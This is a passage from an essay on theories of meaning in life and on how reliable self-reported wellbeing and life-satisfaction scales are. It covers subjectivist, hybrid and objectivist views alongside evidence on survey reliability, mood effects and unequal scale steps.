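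Taylor then imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones more than anything else. He can now do what he most wants for ever. At first Taylor insists that this adds no meaning, since the stones still roll back and nothing comes of the work. But Taylor changes his mind after reconsidering the temple. Once Sisyphus had finished it, he would have nothing to do for eternity except admire it, and Taylor thinks this would be infinitely boring. Human achievements don't last as long as the temple anyway. The family who built a farmhouse that now lies in ruins didn't need it to last, because they cared about building it and living in it. Taylor concludes that meaning comes "from within us".

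This is subjectivism, the view that a life has meaning if the person cares in the right way about what they are doing. On Taylor's version, the contented collector has a meaningful life. The despairing benefactor's work has a point, as the temple does, but it lacks the kind of meaning Taylor thinks is worth having.

Taylor's argument from boredom is not enough to establish subjectivism, because Sisyphus could start a second temple and would then have both lasting results and something to do. Taylor also seems to have reconsidered his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 1987 essay of his among theories on which meaning depends on something objective, in this case creativity. On that theory, enjoying his task would not be enough to give Sisyphus's life meaning, because rolling the same stone for ever is not creative.

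### Wolf's hybrid view

Wolf argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". In her view, people have to love something worth loving and do more than admire it, such as create or protect it.

Wolf argues that to find an activity fulfilling, a person has to see it as good in some way that doesn't depend on their own enjoyment. Eating a perfectly ripe peach is a great pleasure, but few people would call it fulfilling. So the drug has either deluded Taylor's Sisyphus into seeing value in stone-rolling that isn't there, or dulled his mind so that he no longer notices how futile the work is. He feels much better in both cases, but he has also lost something. The contented collector may have made a mistake like the deluded Sisyphus's, so on Wolf's view the ball of string doesn't make their life meaningful.

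Doing something valuable is not enough to give a life meaning either. Suppose Sisyphus's stone frightens away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. If he neither knows nor cares, it is hard to see how this gives his life more meaning. People on an assembly line may know their work is valuable and still reasonably feel that their lives lack something. Wolf would therefore say that the despairing benefactor gets little or no meaning from the charity.

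Wolf gives two reasons why people need their activities to have value apart from their own enjoyment. They can look at their lives from the outside and want to see something to be proud of, and they don't want to be alone. Someone who works on something of independent value belongs to a community of people who could appreciate it, even if, like a scorned artist, they haven't met any of them. Merely believing that one's work has this value doesn't satisfy the need, just as a lonely person doesn't acquire friends by imagining them.

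Wolf is cautious about which activities qualify. Useful or challenging ones are good candidates, as are those that develop a person's abilities. Proportion also matters, since a goldfish's comfort may be worth something, but not enough to justify devoting a life to it. Wolf thinks nobody has special authority on the question, and expects that almost anything large numbers of people have valued for a long time is valuable. Some cases remain doubtful, such as racing lawn mowers, and Wolf admits to having no satisfactory theory of what makes value objective.

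### Metz's objectivism

Metz thinks that enjoying or loving what you do can add meaning but isn't necessary for it. On this view, meaning belongs mainly to actions, and how much an action has depends partly on its causes and effects. Waving a wand to stop a flood has virtually no meaning. Digging a ditch that has a good chance of stopping the flood has some, even if it fails, and digging one that works has more. A life can also gain meaning after death, because the effects of its actions can continue. Van Gogh's life became more meaningful when later generations admired his paintings, although he became no happier.

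Objectivists and Wolf agree about the contented collector but not about the despairing benefactor. Objectivists like Metz hold that saving thousands of lives gives the benefactor's life considerable meaning, and that taking pride in the work would give it more.

Kauppinen (2014), in *Meaning and Happiness*, defends another objectivist theory, on which the most meaningful lives centre on challenging projects that build on the past and achieve something valuable. Kauppinen objects that if fulfilment were necessary for meaning, nobody could be wrong to feel that their life was meaningless. Yet a depressed doctor can surely fail to appreciate how much good they are doing. Kauppinen agrees that accidental benefits, as in the vultures example, don't count, but thinks this only shows that the benefits must be connected with the person's aims. The benefactor is trying to save lives, so the charity's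 results count even if they bring the benefactor no joy.

Wolf can answer part of this objection. Leo Tolstoy for a time saw no value in his novels, but he had presumably been absorbed in writing them, so Wolf can say that he was wrong about his past. This reply doesn't help with a benefactor who never felt anything for the work. Kauppinen notes that Wolf later allowed attachments other than fulfilment to satisfy the requirement, but the benefactor may have none of those either.

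The two sides may be thinking of different situations. Wolf observes that people who complain that their own lives lack meaning usually miss a feeling of fulfilment, but when they call other people's lives meaningful, they are thinking of what those people did. Someone could admire the benefactor's life without wanting to live it. Kauppinen disputes the first claim, arguing that people who worry that their lives are empty worry that they really are empty, not just that they feel that way. If they wanted only the feeling of fulfilment, they would welcome an injection like the one the gods gave Sisyphus.

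### Frankl and the psychologists

Much of the psychology of meaning goes back to Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, Frankl argued that people need meaning more than pleasure, and that they can find it by creating something, by experiencing something good or loving someone, or by facing unavoidable suffering well. The last was the most distinctive. In a passage Metz quotes, Frankl says even a prisoner with almost no chance to create or enjoy anything can remain "brave, dignified and unselfish", and so give life a deeper meaning.

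Metz accepts that attitudes can add some meaning, but doubts that they could make a whole life meaningful without any action. People dread being held in a concentration camp partly because it would stop them from helping others or creating anything. Frankl's examples don't depend entirely on attitude, since they include prisoners who comforted others and gave away their last piece of bread.

Frankl believed that people discover meaning in the world rather than invent it, which puts him closer to Wolf and Metz than to Taylor. Psychologists needed something measurable to test his ideas, and in 1964 James Crumbaugh and Leonard Maholick published the Purpose in Life test, a questionnaire based on Frankl's theory. It was one of the older scales that Steger and colleagues later tried to improve on. These questionnaires measure whether people feel that their lives have meaning, and according to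 Kauppinen, psychologists now usually define meaning this way too. Roy Baumeister and colleagues, for example, define it as a person's assessment of whether their life has purpose and value. Someone who feels they have found meaning would therefore get a high score even if, in Frankl's sense, they had not.

### Whether meaning is part of wellbeing

Wolf asks whether a more meaningful life is also better for the person living it. She uses the example of a woman who adopts a child with severe disabilities, knowing that this will probably bring her more stress and less pleasure.

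For Kauppinen, happiness and meaning are separate parts of wellbeing, so a gain in meaning could leave the mother better off overall even if she is less happy for the rest of her life. Other philosophers think meaning is distinct from wellbeing and can conflict with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people can gain meaning by sacrificing their own good, as many imagine Mother Teresa did. On this view, the adoption might make the mother's life more meaningful but worse for her.

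The case raises problems for both positions. If meaning counts for a lot within wellbeing, the mother may have made no sacrifice on balance, yet people admire her partly for making one. Kauppinen could reply that the extra meaning doesn't always make up for the lost happiness. Those who treat meaning as separate from wellbeing have to explain how something can be worth having in her life for its own sake without being good for her. Woodard, in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, argues that it is hard to defend both parts of the usual view, that meaning is good for its own sake and that it is distinct from every other such good.

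Hammerton argues in *The Good Life Paradox* that "meaning" may just be another name for part of wellbeing, since theories of both appeal to the same goods, such as love, knowledge and achievement. The standard examples of a difference are also less convincing than they look. A freedom fighter who dies for her country's independence seems to make her life more meaningful but worse for her. But if she wanted independence more than a long life, a desire theorist can say that dying for it was best for her. A desire theorist can also say that posthumous fame was good for van Gogh, if he wanted it. Hedonists can't say this in either case, because neither person experienced the benefit. So whether meaning is part of wellbeing depends partly on which theory of wellbeing is correct.

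Hammerton proposes that meaning and wellbeing consist of the same goods but add them up differently. Only the total matters for meaning, whereas wellbeing also depends on balance. If a life spent entirely on research contains 100 units of good and a life that combines research with friendship and art contains 98, the life of pure research is more meaningful, but the mixed one may go better for the person. Hammerton's real-life example is Derek Parfit, who wrote poetry and played jazz trumpet as a student but later gave up nearly everything except philosophy and ate the same food every day to save time. Charles Darwin made a similar choice and regretted losing his taste for poetry. Hammerton thinks Darwin could be right to regret it, even though the narrower life was more meaningful.

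The proposal suits these researchers better than the adoptive mother. She expects to be tired and worried, but her life may be no less varied than before. The role of pleasure is also unclear. Hammerton compares two people who spend their lives watching sitcoms and eating junk food, one of whom enjoys it more. Their lives seem equally meaningless. If pleasure were one of the goods that add up to meaning, the more enjoyable life should be more meaningful. If pleasure counts only towards wellbeing, then meaning and wellbeing don't consist of the same goods after all.

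Wolf doubts that there is always an answer to whether the mother is better off. Meaning and happiness are both ingredients of a good life, but there is no exact measure of how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. The mother may not care about the answer anyway, because she is glad to have the child for the child's sake. A researcher who chooses a hard problem over an easier life may feel the same about the problem.

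Whether meaning is part of wellbeing could still matter to a friend who wants only what is best for the mother. If it is, the friend might encourage the adoption for the mother's sake. If meaning is a separate value, a friend who expects her to be less happy has a reason to warn her, even while admiring her for going ahead. Neither view implies that she is making a mistake just because she is predicted to be less happy.

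### The gap between feeling and meaning

If Wolf or the objectivists are right, a person can honestly report a strong sense of meaning and be wrong about whether their life is meaningful. Wolf describes a new lawyer who sees defending an unscrupulous company as a noble cause, and a film star's assistant who believes the star's every whim is of national importance. Kauppinen imagines someone who spends a lifetime filling in timesheets that others will shred without reading. All three might rate their activities 9 out of 10 for being worthwhile. The despairing benefactor might give a rating of 2, which an objectivist would also call wrong.

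Suppose the person choosing between the two jobs compares meaning scores instead of happiness scores. They predict an 8 for the $140,000 job, because everyone at the company treats its product as a mission, and a 6 for the job with more sleep. Wolf and Metz would want to know what the product does. If it is useless, the person may only be predicting that they will come to share the company's illusion.

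Replacing a happiness score with a meaning score doesn't avoid the experience machine problem either, since the machine could produce a sense of purpose as easily as pleasure. Kauppinen argues that the two scores partly measure the same thing. In Kauppinen's view, a sense of meaning consists of pride in what one has done, fulfilment in what one is doing and confidence about where one's life is heading. Happiness consists of moods, emotions and pleasures, weighted by how much each shapes what a person notices and wants to do. Pride, fulfilment and confidence shape these things a great deal, so they are a central part of happiness. If this is correct, someone who records their sense of meaning gets a fuller measure of their happiness, but still has no direct measure of the meaning in their life.

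The score can still be useful evidence. As with life satisfaction, someone whose rating stays at 3 all year should probably find out why. They may be depressed, or the work may really be pointless. To tell which, they would have to look at the work itself, for example by asking who benefits from it and how it looks to people outside the company. Wolf thinks people judge what is worthwhile better when they compare their judgements with others' and learn about other ways of living.

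There is more reason to be wary of making the score a goal. Kauppinen says that people automatically get the sense of purpose when they believe their lives have a real purpose. Someone could raise their score by talking themselves into that belief, without doing anything more worthwhile. Wolf says that people who try too hard to live meaningfully may fail, because meaning requires an interest in things other than oneself. For example, a person who visits a friend in hospital to feel that life is worthwhile is already thinking less about the friend.

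### The subjectivist's reply

These warnings assume that some activities are objectively more worthwhile than others. Subjectivists doubt this, and Wolf's admission that nobody has a satisfactory theory of objective value gives them some support. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, argues that typical counterexamples to subjectivism, such as the contented collector, don't justify requiring objective value for meaning.

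Some subjectivists accept that the ball of string makes the collector's life meaningful. Others require more than enjoyment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheshire Calhoun holds that people must judge that they have good reason to value an activity highly for its own sake. Many string collectors would probably admit that they have no such reason, but a few might insist that they do, and Calhoun's view would then imply that their lives are meaningful.

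If a subjectivist theory is correct, a meaning score comes much closer to measuring meaning. This is especially true of Calhoun's version, because the survey question about worthwhile activities asks for a similar judgement. The score can still differ from the meaning in a person's life, since an answer may reflect a bad week rather than what the person cares about most. Some subjectivists also hold that meaning comes from achieving one's most important goals, and people can be wrong about whether they have done so. These subjectivists can explain the shredded timesheets without a theory of objective value. If the worker wanted someone to use the timesheets, the work failed by the worker's own standards.

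Taylor's injection is a harder problem for subjectivists. If caring about an activity is enough to make it meaningful, a person in a pointless job could gain as much meaning from a drug that made them love it as from finding a better job. Raymond Belliotti, another subjectivist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires people to have freely created or accepted their projects, which would presumably exclude the drugged Sisyphus. But Belliotti then has the same difficulty as Sumner in distinguishing manipulation from an ordinary upbringing.

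## Tests of whether the answers are reliable and what respondents have in mind

Even if life satisfaction or pleasant feeling is what makes a life good, a 7 on a survey doesn't necessarily correspond to any particular amount of it. Psychologists check this by testing whether the answers are consistent (reliability) and whether they measure the right thing (validity). Validity requires some reliability, because answers that vary randomly can't closely track anything.

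### Asking the same question twice

The usual test of reliability is to ask people the same question again before much has changed in their lives. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* treats each answer as a true value plus a random error. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers has a simple meaning:

reliability = variation in true values ÷ variation in answers

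A correlation of 1 would mean the answers contained no random error, and a correlation of .6 would mean 40% of the variation in answers was random error.

In 2008, Alan Krueger and David Schkade found a correlation of about .6 between people's ratings of their life satisfaction two weeks apart. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reported correlations of about .67 for single questions about life as a whole and about .80 for the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale, with an average gap of nearly four weeks. The five-item scale is expected to have a higher correlation because random errors in the five answers partly cancel out.

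Some people's satisfaction may really have changed in those weeks, which would make the questions look less reliable than they are. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, describes a study that nearly rules this out by asking about life satisfaction at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview. Few lives change much in an hour, yet the two answers correlated at only .62. The questions in between don't seem to have distorted the second answer, because both answers matched the same people's ratings from earlier years equally well. So a good deal of the disagreement between two answers is probably noise. Surveys that question the same people for many years give somewhat higher estimates of the reliability of a single satisfaction question, between .67 and .75.

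That is respectable for a question that takes a few seconds to answer. Lucas also reports that single questions and longer scales have very similar correlations with other facts about people's lives, so a survey with thousands of respondents loses little by using a single question. Someone rating only their own life has more reason to use a longer scale.

### Checking the answers against other evidence

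*The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) points out that researchers can check a reported height with a tape measure but have no such standard for wellbeing. They therefore have to support the validity of wellbeing measures with several kinds of indirect evidence.

One check is to read the questions. The Oxford Happiness Scale includes the statement "I think I look extremely attractive", which Lucas gives as an example of doubtful content. Happy people may be more inclined to agree with it, but attractive people may be too. The standard life satisfaction question doesn't have this problem, although it could still get poor answers.

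Another check is to ask a friend or relative to rate the person's satisfaction. Lucas cites a meta-analysis in which these ratings had an average correlation of .42 with people's own. Mistakes by both raters lower this correlation. If people's own ratings correlate with their true satisfaction at *a*, their friends' ratings correlate with it at *b*, and the mistakes are unrelated, the two ratings should correlate at *a* × *b*. A figure of .42 would fit if *a* and *b* were both about .65, or if *a* were .8 and *b* were .53. But the mistakes could easily be related. Someone who pretends to be cheerful around friends may do the same with an interviewer, and then the ratings would agree without either being right.

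Evidence about places avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of anyone's happiness. *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being* (Oswald and Wu, 2010) compares two rankings of American states. The first is based on a survey in which 1.3 million people rated their satisfaction with life on a four-point scale. Oswald and Wu adjusted the answers for income, age, education, marriage, employment and similar differences to isolate the effect of the state itself. Other economists had compiled the second ranking from facts such as sunshine, commuting time, crime, air quality and local taxes. They weighted these facts using wages and house prices, on the theory that people will accept lower pay or more expensive housing to live somewhere pleasant.

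The two rankings correlated at .6. New York came last on both. Some states didn't fit the pattern, such as Hawaii, which had the second most satisfied residents but came 38th on the objective ranking. The objective figures were also from 1990, at least 15 years before the survey. Even so, people choosing numbers at random, or saying what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, would be unlikely to produce such a match.

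The result is better evidence for averages than for individual answers. The survey had about 24,000 respondents per state, so nearly all the random error in the state averages cancelled out. The averages of the most and least satisfied states differed by only 0.12 points, while individual answers had a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 0.6, so nobody could guess which state a person lived in from their rating.

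Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested instead whether individuals' satisfaction ratings predicted what they did next. They used surveys that had followed people in Germany for 34 years, in Britain for 25 and in Australia for 20. In all three countries, the less satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health in one year, the more likely they were to move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital, respectively, by the next.

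They then compared each rating with a set of facts about the person, including income, education, employment, marital status and number of children. The single rating was the better predictor in 9 of 12 comparisons, though many of the margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the facts explained 8.9%. The rating had its largest relative advantage in predicting job changes in Britain, where the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%.

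This study is useful to someone tracking their own life because its models compare people with themselves. A person whose job satisfaction falls below their own usual level becomes more likely to leave, even if their usual level is high. But the ratings were about particular parts of life, and a rating of life as a whole may not predict decisions as well. People can also resign from a job they enjoy because it has no future, and a low rating might express that judgement rather than a bad feeling. So the evidence is slightly more useful to a desire theorist, who wants to know what people want, than to a hedonist.

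Ratings of life as a whole predict some important outcomes. According to Lucas, people with low life satisfaction are more likely to show suicidal behaviour, and people with higher incomes are consistently more satisfied. One would expect both results if the ratings were valid.

### Mood, weather and the order of questions

For a long time many researchers doubted that these answers were reliable, largely because of experiments from the 1980s. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked 61 students to describe a recent happy or sad event in detail. They then asked the students, as part of a supposedly unrelated task, how satisfied they were with their lives. Students who had described a happy event reported much higher satisfaction. In a second experiment, the researchers interviewed 84 people on days with pleasant or unpleasant weather,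 and those interviewed in pleasant weather reported higher life satisfaction.

The effect disappeared when the researchers drew people's attention to the cause of their mood, for instance by mentioning the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their current mood as evidence about their lives instead of working out how satisfied they are, unless something reminds them that the mood has another cause.

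Schwarz later also reported that people who had just found a dime on a copying machine were more satisfied with their lives. Football fans were more satisfied with their lives after their team won than after it drew. Fritz Strack and colleagues found that students' satisfaction with dating was much more closely related to their satisfaction with life when they were asked about dating first, apparently because the question had put dating on their minds. If people's answers depend on a dime or the previous question, they are a poor guide to choosing a job.

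Lucas gives two reasons for distrusting these experiments. They were very small: the mood studies averaged 11 people per condition. Their effects were also too large to be plausible. A sad memory is supposed to lower satisfaction by lowering mood, so it should affect satisfaction less than mood. For example, a memory that lowers mood by one standard deviation might lower satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. The published effects on satisfaction typically ranged from 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the effects such exercises usually have on mood itself.

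Yap and colleagues, whose work Lucas describes, ran nine replications of the experiments with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most found no significant effect. The combined effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average. If answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, a reasonable round figure, that is a difference of 0.3 points. In another study, people's moods varied considerably over three months while their life satisfaction hardly changed.

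The evidence on weather is less consistent. Lucas and a colleague found no effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction among almost a million Americans. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier*, reports that people in a very large Chinese dataset were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days. Australian data that follow the same people over time also show an effect of day-to-day weather, about as large as that of acquiring a mild disability. The weather may well matter a little, at least in some places, but these effects come from very large datasets, and an experiment with 84 people would have had little chance of detecting them.

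Estimates of the effect of question order have also shrunk. A meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that asking about one part of life before life as a whole usually makes only a small difference to the answers. They argue that people already consider their health and relationships when they judge their lives, so a reminder adds nothing. Reminding people of local buses also has little effect, because few think buses matter to their satisfaction with life.

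Angus Deaton found a substantial order effect in a large sample. Americans whom Gallup asked about politics just before asking them to rate their lives gave noticeably lower ratings than those who weren't asked about politics. The effect went away when Gallup added a question that turned people's attention back to their own lives. Of the early sceptics' concerns that have held up, this is probably the most important, and it shows that context can matter even in a good survey. The effect is easy to prevent, but a government that added political questions one year without guarding against it could mistake the result for a fall in national wellbeing.

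People may not carefully review their lives before they answer. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean*, a handbook chapter, says they might assess each part of life and combine the results, rely on whatever comes to mind, or recall an opinion they already hold about how happy they are. In a survey of about 3,000 Americans by Daniel Benjamin and others, the typical respondent took under 13 seconds to read and answer a wellbeing question. That is little time for a careful assessment but enough to recall an opinion. Recall would explain why answers are fairly stable and hard to influence. But the answers could then be out of date if people don't revise their opinion of their lives as soon as their lives change.

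### What people think the question is about

The main aim of the same survey was to find out what people have in mind when they answer. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean*, asked each respondent one of eight wellbeing questions, chosen at random. They then asked how much weight the respondent had given to various parts of life, periods of time and groups of people. Respondents answered by moving sliders, and the researchers converted the slider positions to numbers from 0 to 100.

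People may not know how they arrived at an answer, and may invent an explanation afterwards. Respondents said they gave most weight to income and financial security, family life, and physical and mental health. Two results offer some reassurance that such reports are accurate. Across 12 parts of life, the average weights correlated at .77 with estimates from an earlier survey in which people chose between improvements in different parts of their lives. People who answered a question about meaning also reported giving more weight to purpose, as one would expect.

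The results for time varied much more. One respondent gave full weight to "right this moment" and "today" and none to anything else. Another gave full weight to their entire life, including what they expected from the future, and none to the present. After a terrible week following ten good years, the first might truthfully answer 3 and the second 8. On average, people who answered the standard questions about happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder put most weight on the present but also counted the past and future.

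Economists who use these answers to put a price on misfortunes need to know which period respondents are considering. Suppose survey data suggest that being unemployed lowers satisfaction as much as having $30,000 less income. If people are rating their lives at present, compensating someone for a year without work would take a single payment of about $30,000. If they are rating their whole lives, the income figure reflects what they expect to earn every year, so full compensation for that year without work could take $30,000 annually, and the same data would support benefits many times as generous.

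Benjamin and colleagues found that unemployed people seem to put more weight on the present when they rate their satisfaction, while people with jobs are more inclined to consider their entire lives. In UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, Benjamin suggests that unemployed people might answer differently if they thought about their whole lives. An employed person having an awful year may still give a fairly high rating because they expect things to improve. So part of the gap in satisfaction between the two groups could arise because they interpret the question differently.

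It is unclear how large a part this plays. When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for the time spans respondents had considered, their estimates of how unemployment and other circumstances relate to wellbeing didn't change. When they adjusted for the groups of people respondents had considered, the unemployment gap became 7% larger. These results give no sign that unemployed people only appear less happy because they focus on the present. However, the sliders are a crude measure, and the adjustment for time may have missed much of the real difference.

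Respondents also differed in whose lives they were rating. Even when the question was "how happy would you say you are?", three quarters gave some weight to people besides themselves. Those who did so and went on to give details gave their immediate family clearly the second most weight, after themselves, for nearly every question. On average, they gave themselves a weight of 80 and their family 60 when the question was about "your overall personal well-being", compared with 73 and 72 when it was about "you and your family".

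Anyone who counts their family's wellbeing as well as their own when choosing a job may count some of it twice. Someone who predicts a wellbeing score of 6 for themselves in a better-paid job may already have lowered that score because their children would miss them in the evenings. If they then add up predicted scores for the whole family, the children's disappointment is included in both the parent's score and the children's.

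### What the ladder brings to mind

People also picture social rank as a ladder, so the ladder question may lead respondents to think about status. In 2024 August Nilsson and colleagues analysed the words that about 1,600 British adults used to explain how they understood different versions of the question. The usual version, which describes a ladder with a top and a bottom, led people to mention wealth and power more, and relationships less, than versions without these features. Asking about the most harmonious life instead of the best possible life reduced mentions of wealth and power the most.

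If the picture of a ladder makes people think of money, ladder scores may exaggerate how much money matters to wellbeing, and someone who used them to choose between the two jobs might favour the $140,000 one too strongly. The slider results support this only weakly. Ladder respondents concentrated slightly more on themselves than people who answered the other standard questions. But they gave income about as much weight as people who answered the life satisfaction question, so people who think of wealth when explaining the scale may not give it more weight when choosing a number.

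A correlation between ladder scores and income doesn't prove bias either. In *How to Measure Happinesses*, Schimmack criticises researchers who assume that a wellbeing measure must be biased if it is closely related to national wealth. Money buys food, shelter, medicine and education, so a measure that ignored them would also need to be justified. To show that the ladder overstates the importance of money, researchers would need evidence of how much money really matters, which is what they were using the ladder to find out.

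Answers to different questions are not interchangeable. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues assigned respondents to questions at random, and the median answer was 6 on the ladder and 8 for both happiness and life satisfaction. Someone who rated their last job on the ladder and their present job on the life satisfaction scale could see a two-point change that came entirely from the wording.

### One person's ratings and a group's average

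Most of this evidence comes from averages over many people, but a person choosing between two jobs has only their own ratings. They might try both jobs and give one rating in each. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of .67, the random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − .67), or about 1.15 points. The difference between the two ratings includes both errors, so its error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the person were truly one point more satisfied in the job with more sleep, the ratings would still put the jobs in the wrong order about 27% of the time.

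Repeating the question makes the comparison much more reliable. With ten ratings in each job, the error in the difference falls to about 0.5 points, and the averages would be in the wrong order only about 3% of the time. The amount of error assumed here comes from surveys of many people, and some individuals are surely more consistent than others. The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated, so ten ratings from one week with a bad cold would reduce the error by less than this.

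A large survey also reduces random error by averaging, so it can detect differences far too small for one person to notice in their own life. But averaging doesn't remove an error that a whole group shares. If unemployed people tend to answer about today and employed people about the past decade, interviewing another 100,000 of each won't make their answers comparable.

A person who compares only their own ratings avoids this problem as long as they read the question the same way each time. But the change they want to assess may also change how they read the question. Someone who loses a job, for example, may start thinking about today instead of the past few years, and their rating would then fall by more than their opinion of those years did.

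They can reduce this risk by stating in the question which period and which people it covers. Benjamin and colleagues found that respondents adjusted sensibly to small changes in wording, and recommend that researchers choose wording to suit their purpose. For the two jobs, a suitable question might be "How satisfied have I been with my own life over the past month?", with a separate question about the children.

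## Tests of whether the numbers can be compared across people and over time

Careful wording can make clear which period and which people a question covers, but not what a respondent means by a 7. Respondents judge how satisfied they are and then turn that judgement into a number, using a rule that economists call the reporting function. This rule can differ between people, just as two teachers can agree about the merits of an essay but give it different marks because one is stricter.

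Anyone who averages ratings and compares the averages assumes three things about reporting functions. The first is that the steps are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8. The second is that different people use the same scale, and the third is that each person keeps using the same scale over time. Someone who compares only their own ratings doesn't need the second assumption but still needs the other two.

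### How unequal steps can reverse a comparison

Suppose the person choosing between the two jobs tries each for a year and rates their life every month. In the job with more sleep, every rating is a 6. In the $140,000 job, half the ratings are 3s and half are 8s, averaging 5.5, so the job with more sleep seems better by half a point. But suppose that, for this person, going from 6 to 8 is as big an improvement as four points elsewhere on the scale. Each 8 should then count as a 10, which raises the $140,000 job's average to 6.5 and puts it ahead, even though the person's experience of both jobs is the same.

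The reason is easier to see if one builds up each average a step at a time, adding the size of each step multiplied by the share of ratings at or above the top of that step. The two jobs are level up to 3. All of the first job's ratings reach 6 but only half of the second job's do, so over the three steps from 3 to 6 the first job gains a lead of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. Half of the second job's ratings reach 8 and none of the first job's go above 6, so over the two steps from 6 to 8 the second job makes up 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. With equal steps, the first job finishes half a point ahead. If the upper two steps count double, the second job makes up 2 points and finishes half a point ahead instead.

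This reversal is possible only because each job is ahead on some of the steps. If the year in the $140,000 job had been half 6s and half 8s, that job would not have been behind on any step, and no relabelling that kept the numbers in order could have made it the worse year.

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that almost everything researchers have learned from happiness scales is affected by not knowing whether the steps between answers are equal. Answers show which of two states a respondent considers better, but not by how much, and assigning some other set of numbers to them, in the same order, could reverse virtually any finding. Bond and Lang also pointed out that, even if the steps were equal, some people who answer 10 may be far more satisfied than others who do. If the people who answer 10 in one group are much more satisfied than those in another, the group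 with the lower average score could be the more satisfied one on average.

The second problem seems to be minor in practice. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) collected life satisfaction ratings on both an ordinary scale and a continuous one. The results were nearly identical, even though the continuous scale leaves far less room for hidden differences. In their main reply to Bond and Lang, which concerns the first problem, they accept that many results are reversible in principle, but ask how strangely people would have to use the scale for a reversal to be correct.

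### How unequal the steps are

To answer this, Kaiser and Lepinteur needed a measure of how far a set of steps is from being equal. They take the gaps between neighbouring numbers, as the respondent understands them, and calculate

C = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest standard deviation the gaps could have

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal, and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale and the other steps make no difference. The example of the two jobs has ten gaps, eight of size 1 and two of size 2. As shares of the scale's total length, these have a standard deviation of 0.033. The largest possible standard deviation for ten gaps is 0.3, so C is 0.033/0.3, or 0.11.

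Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how people use the scale. After rating their lives from 0 to 10, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain moved the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. The numbers started in random positions, so that someone who did nothing would not seem to have chosen equal steps. Among those who passed attention and comprehension checks, C averaged 0.17. About 36% said they had wanted the steps to be equal, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5.

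People might space the numbers evenly regardless of how they had used them when rating their lives. Other methods avoid this problem. In one, researchers told a random subset of respondents to treat the steps as equal. If everyone else had been using very unequal steps, the two groups' answers should have differed noticeably, but the comparison implied a C of only 0.12. Another method, which compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with their actual measurements, gave a C of 0.14 for height and 0.17 or 0.24 for weight, depending on the survey.

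Mark Fabian, Kaiser and others interviewed 100 UK residents about how they chose their numbers. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports that the residents rarely described their use of the scale as linear. This is consistent with the experiments, which also found that the steps between numbers aren't perfectly equal. People may be right that their steps are unequal, but the inequality may still be mild.

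To find out whether mildly unequal steps matter, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 articles in leading economics journals and calculated the smallest departure from equal steps that would reverse the direction of each one. About 60% can be reversed if any relabelling is allowed, and about 25% if C can be no higher than 0.20, a limit they consider plausible. However, 81% of the estimates were for background variables that the articles controlled for but whose estimates they did not print, and many of these variables had no clear effect to begin with. Plausible relabelling reversed almost none of the findings that the articles relied on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

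Significance is less secure. Of the significant findings, 15% lost significance under some plausible relabelling, rising to about 85% among those with a *p*-value between .01 and .05. Readers can therefore trust the direction of a strong result, such as the finding that unemployed people are less satisfied, but have reason to be wary of a weak one.

The comparison between the two jobs is less secure than most of the published findings. The relabelling that reversed it had a C of 0.11, which is milder than the average respondent's. The reversal may still be wrong, because a person's larger gaps could be anywhere on the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the pattern differs from one person to the next, with little relation to age, income or other characteristics. These differences partly cancel out in averages over thousands of people, but someone who rates only their own life brings the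 same pattern to every rating, so more ratings won't remove its effect. It would be safer to look at the ratings before averaging them, and to treat a small difference as undecided when each job has both better and worse months than the other.

### Relative sizes and WELLBYs

The direction of an effect is more secure than its size relative to another effect. An effect that pushes people the same way on every step keeps its direction under any relabelling of the scale, but its relative size also depends on which steps it mainly affects. Suppose that losing a job usually moves people from 5 to 3, while a pay rise usually moves them from 7 to 8. Widening the gaps between the lower steps makes unemployment look worse without making the pay rise look any better, so the size of the rise that would make up for unemployment can change a great deal.

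Kaiser and Lepinteur show this with ladder ratings from more than 1.2 million Americans. If the steps are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 a year in extra income to make up for unemployment. If the steps can be unequal, with a C of up to 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Across nine published studies, the average ratio of the effect of unemployment to that of a given proportional change in income ranged from 2 to 5 under plausible relabelling.

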